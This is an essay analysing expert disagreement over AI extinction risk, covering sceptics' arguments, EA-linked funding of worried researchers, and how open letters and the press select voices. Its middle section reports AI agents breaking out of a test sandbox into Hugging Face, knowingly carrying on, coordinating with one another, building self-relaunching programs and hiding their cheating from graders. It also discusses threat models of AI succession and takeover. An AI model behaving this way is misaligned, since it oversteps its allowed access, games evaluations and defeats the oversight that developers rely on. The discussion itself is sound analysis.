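In 2023 Ng told a US Senate forum that the chance of AI causing human extinction was roughly one in 10 million over a century. Hinton's estimate is at least a million times higher. Ng has not softened his view since, and in September 2026 he called warnings of extinction from AI "much more science fiction than science" (Constantin, 2026, *Andrew Ng calls the AI extinction warnings science fiction*).

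Michael Nielsen, who wrote a textbook on neural networks, thinks the demand for a detailed account of the danger is understandable but hard to meet, because the worst threats will probably come from technologies nobody has imagined yet. He took down the book, *Neural Networks and Deep Learning*, in November 2026 and explained why in a notice at the same address (Nielsen, 2026). He worries that AI will suddenly uncover many technologies that are cheap, catastrophic and hard to defend against. He gives fire as a past example, since a match costs a cent and people spend hundreds of billions of dollars a year on fire protection. This is a reason to expect trouble without a detailed account of it, but it depends on AI advancing technology far faster than society can adapt, and Ng could fairly ask for evidence of that.

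The vagueness Ng complains about is a good reason not to be persuaded by other people's arguments, but it can't justify his near certainty that they are wrong. If he allowed a 1% chance that he had misjudged the whole subject, and a 1% risk of extinction if he had, that possibility alone would add one in 10,000 to the risk, a thousand times his estimate.

Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, argued in a 2019 *New York Times* essay that general intelligence is tightly integrated, so a machine could not have superhuman intelligence while lacking common sense about what people want. On this view, the machine in Russell's example would know that someone who asks it to cure cancer does not want it to give everyone tumours.

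The usual reply to Mitchell's objection is that a machine could understand what people want and do something else. In July 2026, for example, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face while trying to pass a test. The Batch's *Halloween 2026* (2026) reports that they recognised the intrusion was out of bounds and unethical, but carried on. The objection works well against stories in which AI misunderstands an instruction, but less well against the worry that training will give AI goals its makers did not intend.

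### Can engineers make AI safe?

LeCun gives a different account of the same break-in. He says the agents were "doing exactly what they've been asked to do" and that the sandboxes, the closed environments meant to contain them, were "leaky and horribly designed". He calls such incidents "totally preventable". In Seoul in October, he said that with suitable standards, developing AI would be safer than building jets, according to *얀 르쿤 "AI 인류 지배는 공상과학"…개발 속도조절론에 반박* (박, 2026).

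Much of the evidence supports LeCun on prevention. Hugging Face analysed the 17,600 actions the agents took in its systems and traced them mostly to faulty test setups and monitoring. OpenAI said that monitors that track a model's reasoning would have flagged the break-in more than a day in advance, but that it had not used them on these tests. Ng's newsletter agrees with LeCun that the remedy is better engineering, not a pause.

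But nobody had asked the agents to do what they did. About 1,200 of them, which OpenAI had meant to isolate, exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files and assigned one another work. About 700 broke into Hugging Face, where they built programs that relaunched themselves when deleted. Most already had the answers they needed but kept going to find out how the test was graded, so that they could hide their cheating. OpenAI blamed training that had rewarded cheating, impossible tasks and agents adopting one another's goals. The relaunching programs are a small example of the self-protection that Omohundro predicted, although they served only the goal of passing a test.

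Companies may also fail to prevent such incidents even if they can. LeCun himself says many AI labs lack a fundamental understanding of cybersecurity, which is a reason to doubt that they will build the safeguards he has in mind. The comparison with jets has a similar weakness. Aircraft became safe partly because investigators learned from crashes, but people who worry about existential risk fear a failure that leaves nobody able to learn from it.

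Princeton researchers Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who contributed to the International AI Safety Report, argue in their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology* that people can keep control of AI without first giving it perfect goals. They propose limiting its access, monitoring it and auditing it, as people do with other risky systems. They also expect AI to take decades to spread through the economy, which would leave time to adapt. They accept that AI can cause serious accidents and that people can misuse it, so they disagree with Hinton mainly about how these problems grow and what to do about them.

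The Hugging Face break-in is a problem for this view because the recommended defences existed but the company had left them off. But rapid progress in AI capabilities does not refute the prediction about adoption, since Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish inventing a capability from putting it to use.

### Is the danger distant?

LeCun also said in Seoul that current AI isn't smart enough to control humanity. He argued that AI advances gradually in many fields, so a system with superhuman powers could not suddenly appear and take over. Dina reports in *A toddler beats ChatGPT* (2026) that LeCun thinks that large language models are a dead end and that machines need "world models" to predict what will happen around them.

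One of his earlier arguments against language models, from a 2023 talk, was mathematical. He assumed that each token (a word or part of a word) has some probability *e* of taking an answer off course, and that a model can't recover from an error. If errors are independent, an answer of *n* tokens stays correct with probability (1 − *e*)ⁿ. With an error rate of 0.1%, a 10,000-token answer has about one chance in 22,000 of staying correct.

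The prediction that this would keep language models from long, reliable reasoning has failed. In September 2026, OpenAI's agents solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a question about the equations of fluid flow that carries a million-dollar prize and takes a very long chain of correct steps to solve. The formula fails because such systems can check their work and fix mistakes. LeCun now exempts mathematics and software from his claim that AI merely reproduces what people already know. That exception is large because AI would need skill in both to help design its successors.

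His wider claim, that language models will never reach general intelligence, is still open. Sutton takes a similar view. According to Constantin (2026), in *Richard Sutton leaves Carmack to start his own AI lab*, he says current deep-learning methods are "weak and inefficient" and need fundamentally new ideas. In *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, an interview with the venture capital firm Sequoia Capital, he says that language models are roughly a quarter of intelligence and that a real mind never stops learning. But a system doesn't need a complete mind to be dangerous. The agents that broke into Hugging Face were built on the kind of model that both men consider inadequate.

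Both men have also founded companies to supply what they think is missing. Sutton's Oak Lab aims to build a mind with a trillion parameters that keeps learning and runs on 20 watts, about as much power as a human brain uses. If either company succeeds, the danger will no longer be distant. Nielsen once thought that AGI was many decades away and that people would solve its problems as they arose. He changed his mind because the technology advanced much faster than he expected.

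### Does the concern distract from present harms?

Marcus called for global oversight of AI in 2023 but has since grown more impatient with talk of extinction. When a former Anthropic researcher suggested on television that humanity might not be here in five years, Marcus (2026) replied in *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans* that viewers need not worry about that scenario. He wrote that AI is already doing harm and that the constant focus on the end of the world has made things worse. He was rejecting a particular forecast and the public focus on extinction, which is compatible with thinking AI is dangerous.

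Michael I. Jordan, a pioneer of machine learning and an emeritus professor at Berkeley, told Cerf (2026), in *Michael I. Jordan on AI*, that superintelligence is a "science-fiction term". He doesn't mind people discussing it as science fiction, but thinks it becomes very harmful when it dominates public debate. He says he doesn't see the fear among researchers, only among young staff at AI companies, many of whom he says are not really engineers. But in AI Impacts' 2024 survey, more than half of 1,580 published researchers put the chance of extinction or similarly permanent disempowerment at 10% or more, according to Alexander (2026), in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*.

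Ng has a stronger argument about the harm a false alarm can do. In *How Anti-AI Propaganda Hurts the Public*, he writes that exaggerated fear of nuclear power held the industry back and led to millions of premature deaths from air pollution from other energy sources. AI could also save many lives, so delaying it for no good reason could lead to many deaths. This is a serious argument about what to do, but it doesn't address how likely a catastrophe is. Someone who put the risk at 5% could accept everything Ng says about nuclear power.

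### Sutton on the literature and on succession

Sutton is the clearest case of a leading researcher who studied the arguments and was not persuaded. He told Brownell that the books by Bostrom, Yudkowsky and Tegmark tend to present hypothetical disasters that he doesn't find particularly plausible. He refused when Bengio asked him to sign the 2023 letter calling for a pause. He said he was "extremely disappointed" in Bengio and Hinton, who in his opinion had offered no worthwhile arguments either.

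His own expectations are closer to theirs than this suggests. In a 2023 talk in Shanghai, he urged people to prepare for AI to succeed humanity instead of resisting it. He set out his reasoning in a 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel:

1. Nobody speaks or decides for humanity as a whole.
2. Researchers will eventually work out how intelligence works.
3. They won't stop at the human level.
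4. Over time, the most intelligent agents gain resources and power.

Sutton concludes that power will inevitably pass to AI, or to people whom AI has enhanced. Much of this resembles the classic threat model. The main differences are that he doesn't expect a violent takeover and doesn't think the outcome has to be bad, since people could regard the machines as their offspring. Someone who counts a permanent loss of human power as an existential catastrophe could still see his forecast as a warning.

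The best reply to Sutton is that not every successor would be worth having. If Bostrom's machine that counts grains of sand took over, it would also succeed humanity, but few people would be proud of it. Most people have also not agreed to be succeeded by AI. Sutton's expertise in machine learning lends weight to his view that AI will overtake people, but it gives him no special authority on whether they should welcome it.

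### The split among the Turing laureates

Hinton, Bengio and LeCun have known one another's work for decades. LeCun did postdoctoral research with Hinton in Toronto in the 1980s and later worked with Bengio at Bell Labs. All three have seen the same language models and incidents. Yet in November 2026, six weeks after LeCun dismissed the subject in Seoul, Bengio warned in CBS News' *"We're racing towards huge dangers," AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio says* (2026) that society is not ready for what is coming.

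Hinton and LeCun describe current AI in similar terms. Hinton told Ma that AI systems' main concern is "to achieve whatever goal you give them" and not people's well-being. LeCun says the agents did what they had been asked to do. Hinton finds this alarming because a system pursuing a goal may adopt subgoals that nobody chose, while LeCun finds it reassuring because people choose the goal and build the enclosure. A layperson deciding between them would need to know how systems more capable than any today will behave and how careful companies will be. Knowing how neural networks work helps with the first question, though the three laureates still disagree about it, and helps very little with the second.

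LeCun thinks many people in AI safety "usually have an agenda to push", by which he means effective altruism. He points out that Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei, is married to Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy. Her brother Dario, the chief executive, denies being an effective altruist. Anthropic's ties to effective altruism, however strong, do not explain why LeCun's two fellow laureates are worried.

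With the numbers used earlier for Goldman's argument, an independent expert's acceptance triples the odds that a claim is true. A rejection halves them, because that expert rejects 40% of true claims and 80% of false ones. A layperson who starts out 20% confident in a claim and hears only that Hinton and Bengio accept it ends at 69%. LeCun's rejection lowers this to 53%, and also counting Sutton as a rejection lowers it to 36%.

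These figures are only an illustration, because real experts are not fully independent and Sutton's view is not a simple rejection. But they show why even a long list of eminent people who agree makes a layperson too confident if it omits those who considered the arguments and disagreed. I count Sutton among those who did because he read the books, and Ng because he sought out worried people and asked for their reasons.

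### The sceptics' interests and circles

The sceptics' financial interests are as relevant as those of the worried researchers. LeCun left Meta and is executive chairman of AMI Labs, for which he was raising $1 billion in June 2026 (Constantin, 2026, *Yann LeCun calls xAI a 'failure', warns of AI bubble*). He gains if investors believe that language models are a dead end, and could lose if governments slow AI development. Sutton was at the start-up Keen Technologies before he founded Oak Lab, which also depends on the claim that current methods are inadequate.

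Chuck Schumer's Senate office lists Ng as managing general partner of AI Fund, which invests in AI companies, in *Statements From The Eighth Bipartisan Senate Forum On Artificial Intelligence*. In his statement to that forum, Ng accused large companies of encouraging fear to win regulations that would "pull up the ladder" behind them. He may be right, but his fund's companies would benefit from lighter rules. He has also argued that talk of extinction was frightening school pupils away from AI, and his evidence came from a company in the fund's portfolio.

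These interests are a reason to discount the three men's testimony somewhat, though they can't show that the money came before the scepticism. LeCun was already a sceptic at Meta, which had its own commercial interest in AI. Alexander, who makes a version of the convergence argument, names LeCun as one of the three "godfathers of AI" but mentions his lack of worry only in a parenthesis, next to the fact that he runs a $3 billion AI company. Alexander describes Hinton and Bengio as unaffiliated with any major AI company, although Hinton worked at Google until he decided to speak out. Even without LeCun, the dissenters would include Mitchell, Narayanan and Kapoor, who are academics, and Jordan, who works at a French public research institute. Some of them sell books, but none needs investors to believe that AI is safe.

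The sceptics are not fully independent of one another either. Jordan supervised Ng's doctorate, and within a few weeks in 2026 Jordan, Ng and LeCun all dismissed the fear as science fiction. The phrase is too common to show that anyone copied it, but Ng may have learned some of his assumptions about AI from Jordan. Yet Bengio, who did postdoctoral work with Jordan, and Russell, who taught at the same university as Jordan, both came to fear AI, so these ties would have been a poor guide to which researchers would.

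## Grants to researchers before and after they voiced concern

LeCun, Ng and Sutton have companies that could suffer if governments took the warnings seriously, while the researchers who give the warnings have grants. According to the convergence argument, Hinton, Bengio and others formed their views without EA-linked money. Readers can check this because the main donors publish their grants. Hinton, Bengio and Russell have all received EA-linked money, directly or through an institute. Bengio received it more than five years before his first public warning.

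The table compares dates for these three and for three other senior academics. Amounts are in US dollars.

| Researcher | First public warning | First EA-linked grant | Amount and purpose | Other donors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stuart Russell | November 2013 (talk); April 2014 (article) | 2015, through a shared fund; August 2016, directly | About $340,000 for research; then $5.56 million over five years to launch a centre | Elon Musk, through the shared fund; Leverhulme Trust |
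| Yoshua Bengio | March 2023 (pause letter) | July 2017, to his institute, Mila | $2.4 million over four years for AI safety research | Future of Life Institute, Schmidt Sciences and the Gates Foundation, from 2025 |
| Geoffrey Hinton | May 2023 (after leaving Google) | January 2026, to the University of Toronto | $700,000 for his public work on AI safety | AI Safety Foundation, which presents lectures he co-founded |
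| Thomas Dietterich | None found | 2015, through the same fund as Russell | Research on AI safety | Elon Musk, through the shared fund |
| Andrew Yao | October 2023 (first international dialogue) | None found | | |
| Huang Tiejun | 2021 (paper on the dangers of AGI) | None found | | |

"None found" does not rule out funding. Funders list a grant under the institution that receives it, so their pages would not show a researcher's plane ticket or share in someone else's project.

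A grant can't have caused a warning that came before it, but it can keep the researcher working on the subject, help more people hear the warning, and influence later research. A grant that came before the warning shows that the donor and the researcher were in contact, but not that the money influenced the researcher's opinion.

### Russell's centre

Researchers' concern attracted the money given to the Future of Life Institute in 2015. Russell had been warning in public for over a year when large donations appeared. In January 2015 Musk promised the institute $10 million for research and cited an open letter as his reason. "Here are all these leading AI researchers saying that AI safety is important," he said, according to Robohub's *Elon Musk donates $10M to keep AI beneficial*. Russell was already on the institute's scientific advisory board. Open Philanthropy added $1,186,000 that August,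 according to Good Ventures' *Future of Life Institute*.

The same is true of the much larger grant that launched Russell's Center for Human-Compatible AI in 2016. Open Philanthropy chose him because he seemed more focused on the risks it cared about than any comparably senior mainstream academic it knew of. According to Open Philanthropy's *UC Berkeley Center for Human-Compatible AI*, he would not have announced such a centre without substantial new funding, and staff knew of nobody else likely to provide it soon. The grant's co-investigators and collaborators included senior computer scientists such as Bart Selman and Joseph Halpern at Cornell and Michael Wellman at Michigan. Citing them as outsiders would require checking the same dates.

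Open Philanthropy gave the centre another $200,000 in 2019 for graduate students and postdoctoral researchers, and almost $12 million in 2021, according to Good Ventures' *UC Berkeley*. The grants total about $17.7 million. *Human Compatible* came out in 2019, three years after the first grant. The money cannot explain why Russell was worried in 2013, but it may have helped him write and promote the book that Pearl and Bengio read. He might have written it anyway, since in 1995 he had asked what would happen if AI succeeded, and by 2014 he had given his own alarming answer.

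### Bengio and the 2017 grant

Open Philanthropy granted Mila $2.4 million for technical research on the risks of advanced AI. Open Philanthropy's *Montreal Institute for Learning Algorithms* (2017) dates the grant to July 2017, while Good Ventures' *Montreal Institute for Learning Algorithms* dates it to May. Bengio and his colleagues at the Université de Montréal were to receive $1.6 million, and Joelle Pineau and Doina Precup at McGill University the rest. Open Philanthropy's staff had found "significant overlap" between Bengio's perspective on AI safety and their own. They thought he was one of the best people to bring talented students into the field, and hoped those students would talk to Open Philanthropy's advisers and other grantees.

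Bengio had EA-linked money for AI safety two years before he read the preprint of Russell's book, and he was in contact with people in the field before he had the money. In an online discussion of the grant, *MILA gets a grant for AI safety research*, one commenter recalled that Bengio had been "pretty dismissive" of the issue three years earlier, and thought that year's Future of Life Institute conference had changed his mind. Another gave much of the credit to David Krueger, a student of Bengio's who ran AI safety meetups at Mila. If these strangers' recollections are right, a student and a conference got Bengio interested in safety before Open Philanthropy paid him to work on it.

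The timing does not suggest that the grant caused Bengio's later alarm. The four-year grant would have ended in 2021, when, by his own account, he still thought human-level AI was decades to centuries away. In November 2021, Open Philanthropy gave Mila another $237,931, but this was for research on AI consciousness with the Oxford institute where Bostrom worked. Bengio changed his mind only after trying ChatGPT, and Hinton, who had no such grant, changed his within the same few months.

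The grant could still have mattered indirectly. When Bengio went looking for safety research in early 2023, he had known people in the field for years, and some of them had probably influenced which arguments he took seriously. This makes the critics' case stronger than it would be if he had known no one in the field.

Open Philanthropy had more influence over Bengio's research than over his opinions. He was free to change projects, and some of its advisers had reservations about the ones he proposed. But staff planned to discuss his results with him after six months and then every year, and Open Philanthropy expected not to renew the grant if he spent half or more of the money on directions they did not find promising. A researcher who wanted a renewal would have had a reason to choose problems the donor's advisers considered important, whatever he thought about extinction.

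EA-linked donors have also funded Bengio's work since his warning. In June 2025 he founded LawZero, a non-profit developing an AI system meant to predict and explain without pursuing goals of its own. LawZero (2025) named Open Philanthropy and Jaan Tallinn among its first donors, along with the Future of Life Institute, Schmidt Sciences and the Silicon Valley Community Foundation. Bengio expected the initial $30 million to last about 18 months, according to SiliconANGLE (2025). In September 2026 Canada and Germany committed up to C$300 million, more than the early donations (LawZero, 2026). His work no longer depends on philanthropy, although the early donations may have helped him build something that governments wanted to fund.

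### Hinton and Dietterich

Hinton's $700,000 grant from Good Ventures supports his work as a "high-profile global ambassador for AI safety" and lets him choose the most productive events, according to the University of Toronto's *What happens when AI is smarter than us?* (2026). He began that work in earnest in 2023. The grant is no reason to doubt what he said then, but it means some of his later appearances are not independent of the donors.

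Open Philanthropy has also funded other people at his university. Its *University of Toronto alignment research* lists $80,000 for the researcher Toryn Klassen and $520,000 for work on understanding and controlling machine-learning systems. Because a university is so large, grants like these reveal little about a retired professor's opinions. They would matter more at a small institute such as Mila, which Bengio ran.

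Dietterich received some of the same money as Russell but did not adopt the donors' view of AI risk. The Future of Life Institute (2015) named him and the roboticist Manuela Veloso as recipients in its first round of grants. Open Philanthropy paid for about a sixth of that round. Dietterich later objected to the questions in the AI Impacts survey, which also received Open Philanthropy money, and refused to answer them. His case doesn't show how grants affect other recipients, but it is evidence against the idea that the money buys agreement.

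### The expectation of money

People can also adjust their views to please a donor who has not paid them yet. Russell is unlikely to have done this in 2013, because Open Philanthropy had not begun funding AI safety and Musk had not offered his $10 million. This explanation doesn't fit Hinton either, since he left a senior job at Google at 75 and received nothing from an EA-linked donor for more than two years afterward.

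Dates cannot rule out that Bengio voiced concern in the hope of grants, because in 2023 he already knew which donors paid for safety research, and some of them later helped him start LawZero. But he had shown little interest in their money before. In 2017 he told Open Philanthropy that he could productively use only $400,000 a year for safety research, and it gave him that amount. If he had been hoping for larger grants, he could have raised the alarm then, when few scientists of his standing were doing so and Open Philanthropy was keen to find them.

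Donors can also affect which views outsiders hear without changing anyone's mind. Open Philanthropy looked for senior researchers who already shared its concern and gave them money for students, staff and a centre. Researchers who thought the risk was negligible had no reason to apply. Even if every recipient is sincere, the grants give worried researchers more students and more time to write than they would otherwise have had.

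### Cho's claim about junior researchers

Cho, the New York University researcher who suspects that EA money has drawn junior academics into the field, told Brownell that "academics are always craving funding". Open Philanthropy did hope that Russell's centre would lead more researchers to work on AI safety, and that Bengio's laboratory would help build a "talent pipeline".

Researchers apply when money is available. In 2015, when AI safety barely existed as an academic field, more than 300 researchers and groups applied for the Future of Life Institute's first grants, according to its *FLI 2015 Annual Report* (2016). The institute funded 37 of them. Some applicants may have invented an interest in safety to fit the call, while others may have been interested for years but had no money for the research. We can't tell from the number of applications how many were in each group.

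Government money has a similar effect. AISI's alignment research fund received more than 800 applications from 466 institutions in 42 countries and supported 60 projects, including one at LawZero. If researchers follow British public money into the field as readily as they follow Moskovitz's, then the effect Cho described, though not harmless, is common to academic funding in general rather than peculiar to effective altruism.

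Far more funding is now available to attract young researchers than in 2017. The *AI safety funder bulletin*, a list on the Effective Altruism Forum, gives expected spending for 2026 totaling roughly $1.8 billion, more than half of it from Coefficient Giving. Some of this goes to fairly ordinary computer science, and a researcher could accept such a grant without having any opinion about human extinction. For example, in December 2025 Coefficient Giving awarded $412,500 to a team led by Pascal Poupart of Waterloo and Sriram Ganapathi of Carleton to make AI systems safer and more reliable, as the University of Waterloo's *Professors Pascal Poupart and Sriram Ganapathi awarded Coefficient Giving grant* (2025) reports.

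Recruitment can make experts look more worried as a group even if no individual changes their mind. Suppose two out of ten new graduates fear an AI catastrophe. If grants allow both to stay in research while five of the other eight leave for industry, the worried share of the group rises from 20% to 40%. The steady median in the AI Impacts surveys suggests that no shift this large has happened across the profession, though one could have happened within AI safety.

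A better test of Cho's claim would compare applicants who narrowly won a grant with those who narrowly missed one. The two groups should have started with similar interests, so a later difference in what they studied, or in how likely they thought extinction was, would probably be due to the money. The 2015 round had more than 260 unsuccessful applicants, and their later publications would be a good place to start.

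### The money they already had

The usual reply to suspicion about the famous scientists is that they didn't need the donors' money. Open Philanthropy itself thought Mila was "already fairly well-funded" in 2017. Google had given a team there $3.36 million the year before (*Google Is Stepping Up Its Giving for Artificial Intelligence*, 2016), which was more than Open Philanthropy's entire 2017 grant. Open Philanthropy also noted that many of the most talented researchers passed through Bengio's laboratory before moving to other universities or industry, so Bengio could presumably have found a well-paid job at a company.

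Hinton had a job at Google, and the company has since funded a university chair in his name. According to The Logic, he had left the United States for Canada in the late 1980s because he opposed military funding of AI research. Someone with that history is unlikely to have invented a fear of extinction for $700,000 that he could not have foreseen.

These facts make it very unlikely that anyone bought Hinton's or Bengio's opinions. They are weaker evidence against Gebru's complaint about the research agenda, because even a rich laboratory can take on extra work when somebody offers to pay for it. Russell also had other funding in 2016, including about $280,000 from the American military research agency DARPA and $1.5 million over ten years from the Leverhulme Trust. But most of his money was already committed, and without Open Philanthropy the centre would probably have opened later or not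 at all. The reply is also less convincing for junior researchers. Many could earn more in industry, but those who want to stay at a university have to study something that somebody will fund.

### Who is still outside

On a strict definition, researchers are outside effective altruism only if neither they nor their institutes have ever received EA-linked money. Hinton, Bengio and Russell do not meet this definition. Yao and Huang appear to, judging by published grants, though FAR AI, which has received Open Philanthropy money, helped run the early dialogues that Yao attended.

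Under a looser definition, researchers count as outside if they didn't receive the money before their first public warning. Four of the five meet this definition, and Bengio does not. People who cite him can still argue that ChatGPT changed his mind rather than the 2017 grant, and the dates support them. But they can't say that he had never received the money when he took his public position.

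## How open letters and the press select which researchers are heard

Bengio gave his first public warning by signing a letter drafted by the Future of Life Institute, which also chose whom to ask and publicised the names. AI Governance & Safety Canada cites a similar list, the hundreds of experts who signed the 2023 statement on extinction risk. Even if nobody paid the signatories, people who use such lists to learn what researchers think are hearing from those the organisers sought out.

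### Five public statements

| Statement | Organiser | Claim or request | Signatories |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pause letter, March 2023 | Future of Life Institute | Stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for six months | Over 50,000 within two months |
| Statement on AI Risk, May 2023 | Center for AI Safety | Make reducing the risk of extinction from AI a global priority | Hundreds of scientists and public figures |
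| Statement on Superintelligence, October 2025 | Future of Life Institute | Prohibit superintelligence until scientists broadly agree it will be safe and the public strongly supports it | Over 134,000 by mid-2026 |
| Pro-Human AI Declaration, March 2026 | A coalition that includes the Future of Life Institute | Make AI serve people instead of replacing them | Unions, faith groups and campaign groups |
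| Pacing the Frontier, July 2026 | Employees of AI companies | Develop the means to slow automated AI research | 1,134 at launch |

Brownell reports that Open Philanthropy was a significant donor to the organisers of both 2023 statements, the Future of Life Institute and the Center for AI Safety, though the Future of Life Institute says it has taken none of that money since 2020. Only signatories of the Center for AI Safety's statement endorsed a claim about extinction, and the statement gives no probability.

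The later statements drew more varied signatories. Hinton, Bengio and Russell signed the call to prohibit superintelligence, as did the businessman Richard Branson, according to Fortune (2025). CBS News reports that the organisers included the right-wing media figures Steve Bannon and Glenn Beck to appeal to President Trump's movement. The Center for AI Safety wrote in its newsletter that this broad coalition, with the polling published alongside it, "creates a powerful consensus opinion". Social diversity supports a consensus, in Miller's sense, because it makes a shared bias less likely, but organisers who recruit for diversity can get it whether or not the claim is true. *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026) has endorsers such as the American Federation of Teachers and the actors' union SAG-AFTRA, so it is evidence of political support but hardly of what AI researchers think.

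Pacing the Frontier is more relevant, because everyone who signed it worked at a company building advanced AI. The signatories included Dario Amodei of Anthropic and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta's AI unit, according to SiliconANGLE's *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development* (2026). The letter warns of "a real risk" that AI capabilities will outrun people's ability to understand or control them. *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*, by the blogger Zvi, concludes that many employees of the major companies are "terrified". That is stronger than the letter, which calls the speed of progress hard to predict and asks for tools to slow down if necessary. A list of signatories also can't show how common a view is, which takes a survey. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle,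 2026) describes one in which more than half of the researchers questioned favoured slowing or stopping frontier development.

### How the organisers gathered names

The Future of Life Institute personally approached hundreds of leading researchers and people in industry weeks before it published the pause letter, according to *Why They're Worried* (Struckman and Kupiec, 2023), a paper written for a course at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. Signatories also recruited one another. Bengio asked Sutton, who refused. Sutton told Brownell that nobody asked him to sign the extinction statement two months later. He guessed this was because his answer was obvious by then.

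Ramón Brena, a retired AI researcher in Mexico, signed the pause letter. He was worried about lost jobs and about companies taking people's data without consent. In late May 2023, Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute sent him the extinction statement in an email with the subject line "Invitation to join Hinton, Bengio & Amodei". Tegmark wrote that it was essential to "mainstream and legitimize debate" about AI's most severe risks. Brena thought the idea that AI would wipe out humanity had little scientific basis, and he found the statement's comparison with pandemics manipulative so soon after Covid-19. He considered signing, felt that "something was off", and declined.

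The invitation was legitimate, and most campaigns find supporters the same way. The institute's executive director explained that it had contacted people in its network because the statement reflected a shared goal. But Brena had already signed one warning, and the email used three famous names to persuade him to sign another. If he had accepted, his signature would have depended partly on theirs. Because he refused, he isn't on the list, and readers know about him only because a journalist found him.

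The signatures are genuine. In the Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023), the organisers say they verified each one by email or personal contact, and that no leaders from Meta had signed. The release describes Andrew Barto as "an author" of the standard textbook on reinforcement learning, without naming his co-author, Sutton.

### What people meant by signing

Struckman and Kupiec emailed 143 early signatories of the pause letter, including nearly all those at MIT, and heard from 37. Almost none had much hope of a pause when they signed, and a large majority did not envision the apocalyptic scenario in parts of the letter. Moshe Vardi, a computer scientist at Rice University, signed even though he "disagreed with almost every line". Ricardo Baeza-Yates of Northeastern University thought the request and the reasons for it were both wrong, but expected the main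 signatories to attract public attention. Others wanted to give companies an excuse to be cautious, or to prompt regulators to act. Their worries included misinformation, voice-cloning fraud, lost jobs and people's emotional attachment to chatbots.

The 106 people who did not reply may have been either more or less worried about extinction than those who did. The interviews still show that signing the pause letter is poor evidence that someone fears human extinction.

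The extinction statement is better evidence because nobody could have mistaken it for a letter about jobs. But two of the people interviewed, Barto and Phillip Isola of MIT, signed it as well. Barto had talked to the interviewers about political manipulation and careless engineering, and Isola was "most worried" about countries using AI in war. Both evidently thought extinction deserved attention, but their signatures don't show whether they put its probability at 1% or 50%.

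### What a list of names is worth

Suppose a field has 1,000 experts, of whom 400 are concerned if the risk is serious and 200 if it isn't. A campaign that sets out to publish 100 concerned names can do so in either case, so the list is certain to appear and its likelihood ratio is 1. A reader who put the chance of serious risk at 20% before reading the list should still put it at 20% afterward.

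Now suppose that someone picks ten of the experts at random and finds that four are concerned. The chance of getting exactly four is about 25% if the risk is serious and about 9% if it isn't. The likelihood ratio is:

(0.4 ÷ 0.2)⁴ × (0.6 ÷ 0.8)⁶ ≈ 2.8

The reader's estimate rises from 20% to 42%. Ten experts chosen at random are therefore better evidence than 100 chosen for their opinions, even though most of the ten are unconcerned. Each unconcerned expert lowers the odds by a quarter, and the campaign's list leaves all of them out.

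A list of 300 concerned experts is weak evidence of how common concern is among AI researchers, because the list is easy to fill. AI Impacts found working email addresses for more than 18,000 recently published researchers. If only 2% of them were concerned, a campaign would still have almost 370 people to ask. Campaigns with very different aims can find signatories too. SiliconANGLE reports that in the same month as Pacing the Frontier, Nvidia and other technology companies urged American policymakers not to ban open-source AI models.

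Famous names are scarcer and so more informative. DW's *Top AI executives warn of 'risk of extinction'* notes that Hinton and Bengio headed the list, while their fellow Turing Award laureate LeCun did not sign. A reader can correct for some of the selection by choosing a group first and then counting how many of its members signed. Two of those three laureates did, as did one of the two researchers who wrote the reinforcement learning textbook. This works only if the reader chooses the group without knowing its members' positions, and most people who have heard of the three laureates now know theirs.

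A list of signatories can still show that some people of a given standing are concerned. The signatures disprove the claim that no leading AI scientist takes extinction seriously. The Center for AI Safety partly intended this, since it wanted to create "common knowledge" that a growing number of experts shared the concern.

The list is less useful for showing that outsiders agree, because its signatories include Moskovitz, Tallinn and Holden Karnofsky, then co-chief executive of Open Philanthropy. Counting the outsiders requires checking each name. The signatories also include Mark Beall, the former Pentagon official whose company says it has taken no philanthropic money. His signature supports the convergence argument better than his general remarks about AI risks did, though he signed for himself and not for the Pentagon.

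### The Harvard audience

People also select themselves. On 11 March 2026, Nate Soares, the president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, gave a public talk at Harvard based on *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book he wrote with Yudkowsky. About 180 people came, and 89 answered the same questions before and after the event. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* reports that their median estimate of the chance of human extinction or similar disempowerment was already in the 40–60% range before the talk, while the researchers in the AI Impacts survey gave 5%.

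The figures aren't fully comparable. The Harvard respondents were told to assume that AI companies would proceed largely unimpeded, chose from ranges instead of filling in a blank, and answered more than two years later. These differences could explain part of the gap, but a tenfold difference is hard to explain unless people who come to hear about extinction are unusually worried about it.

Answers to another question support the same conclusion. Before the talk, 93% of the audience agreed with the Center for AI Safety's statement, compared with about 40% of Harvard undergraduates in a 2024 survey that used the same wording. Few undergraduates came to the event, so the two groups also differed in age and occupation.

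After the talk and a discussion that included counterarguments, the audience's median estimate rose to the 60–80% range. Of the 15 people who had heard only a little about the subject before, nine raised their estimates and none lowered them. Of the ten self-described experts, two lowered their estimates and none raised them. Ten people are too few to show that experts resist the argument, and Soares both gave the talk and co-authored the study. Still, the newcomers' reaction is a reason to ask what people heard shortly before signing a statement and who told them.

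### Whom the press covers

Journalists have long relied on a small number of AI experts. *How ChatGPT Changed the Media's Narratives on AI* (2024) cites a study of 30 years of American and British coverage, in which the ten most cited AI scholars took up 70% of the media space. Coverage this concentrated can change greatly if two of those experts change their minds, as two of the most famous did in 2023, even if other researchers' views stay the same.

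Before then, the press's choice of sources mostly favoured the industry's optimism. A 2018 study described in the Reuters Institute's *How news coverage, often uncritical, helps build up the AI hype* found that nearly 60% of British news articles about AI were tied to companies' products, initiatives or announcements. Industry supplied 33% of the sources, almost twice the share from universities. *Disappointment or hype?* (Vicsek, Feher and Nguyen, 2026) analysed 208 articles published in three leading American newspapers between mid-2021 and mid-2022. Their tone was generally cautious, but more positive when the only people discussing an AI tool were its makers or sellers.

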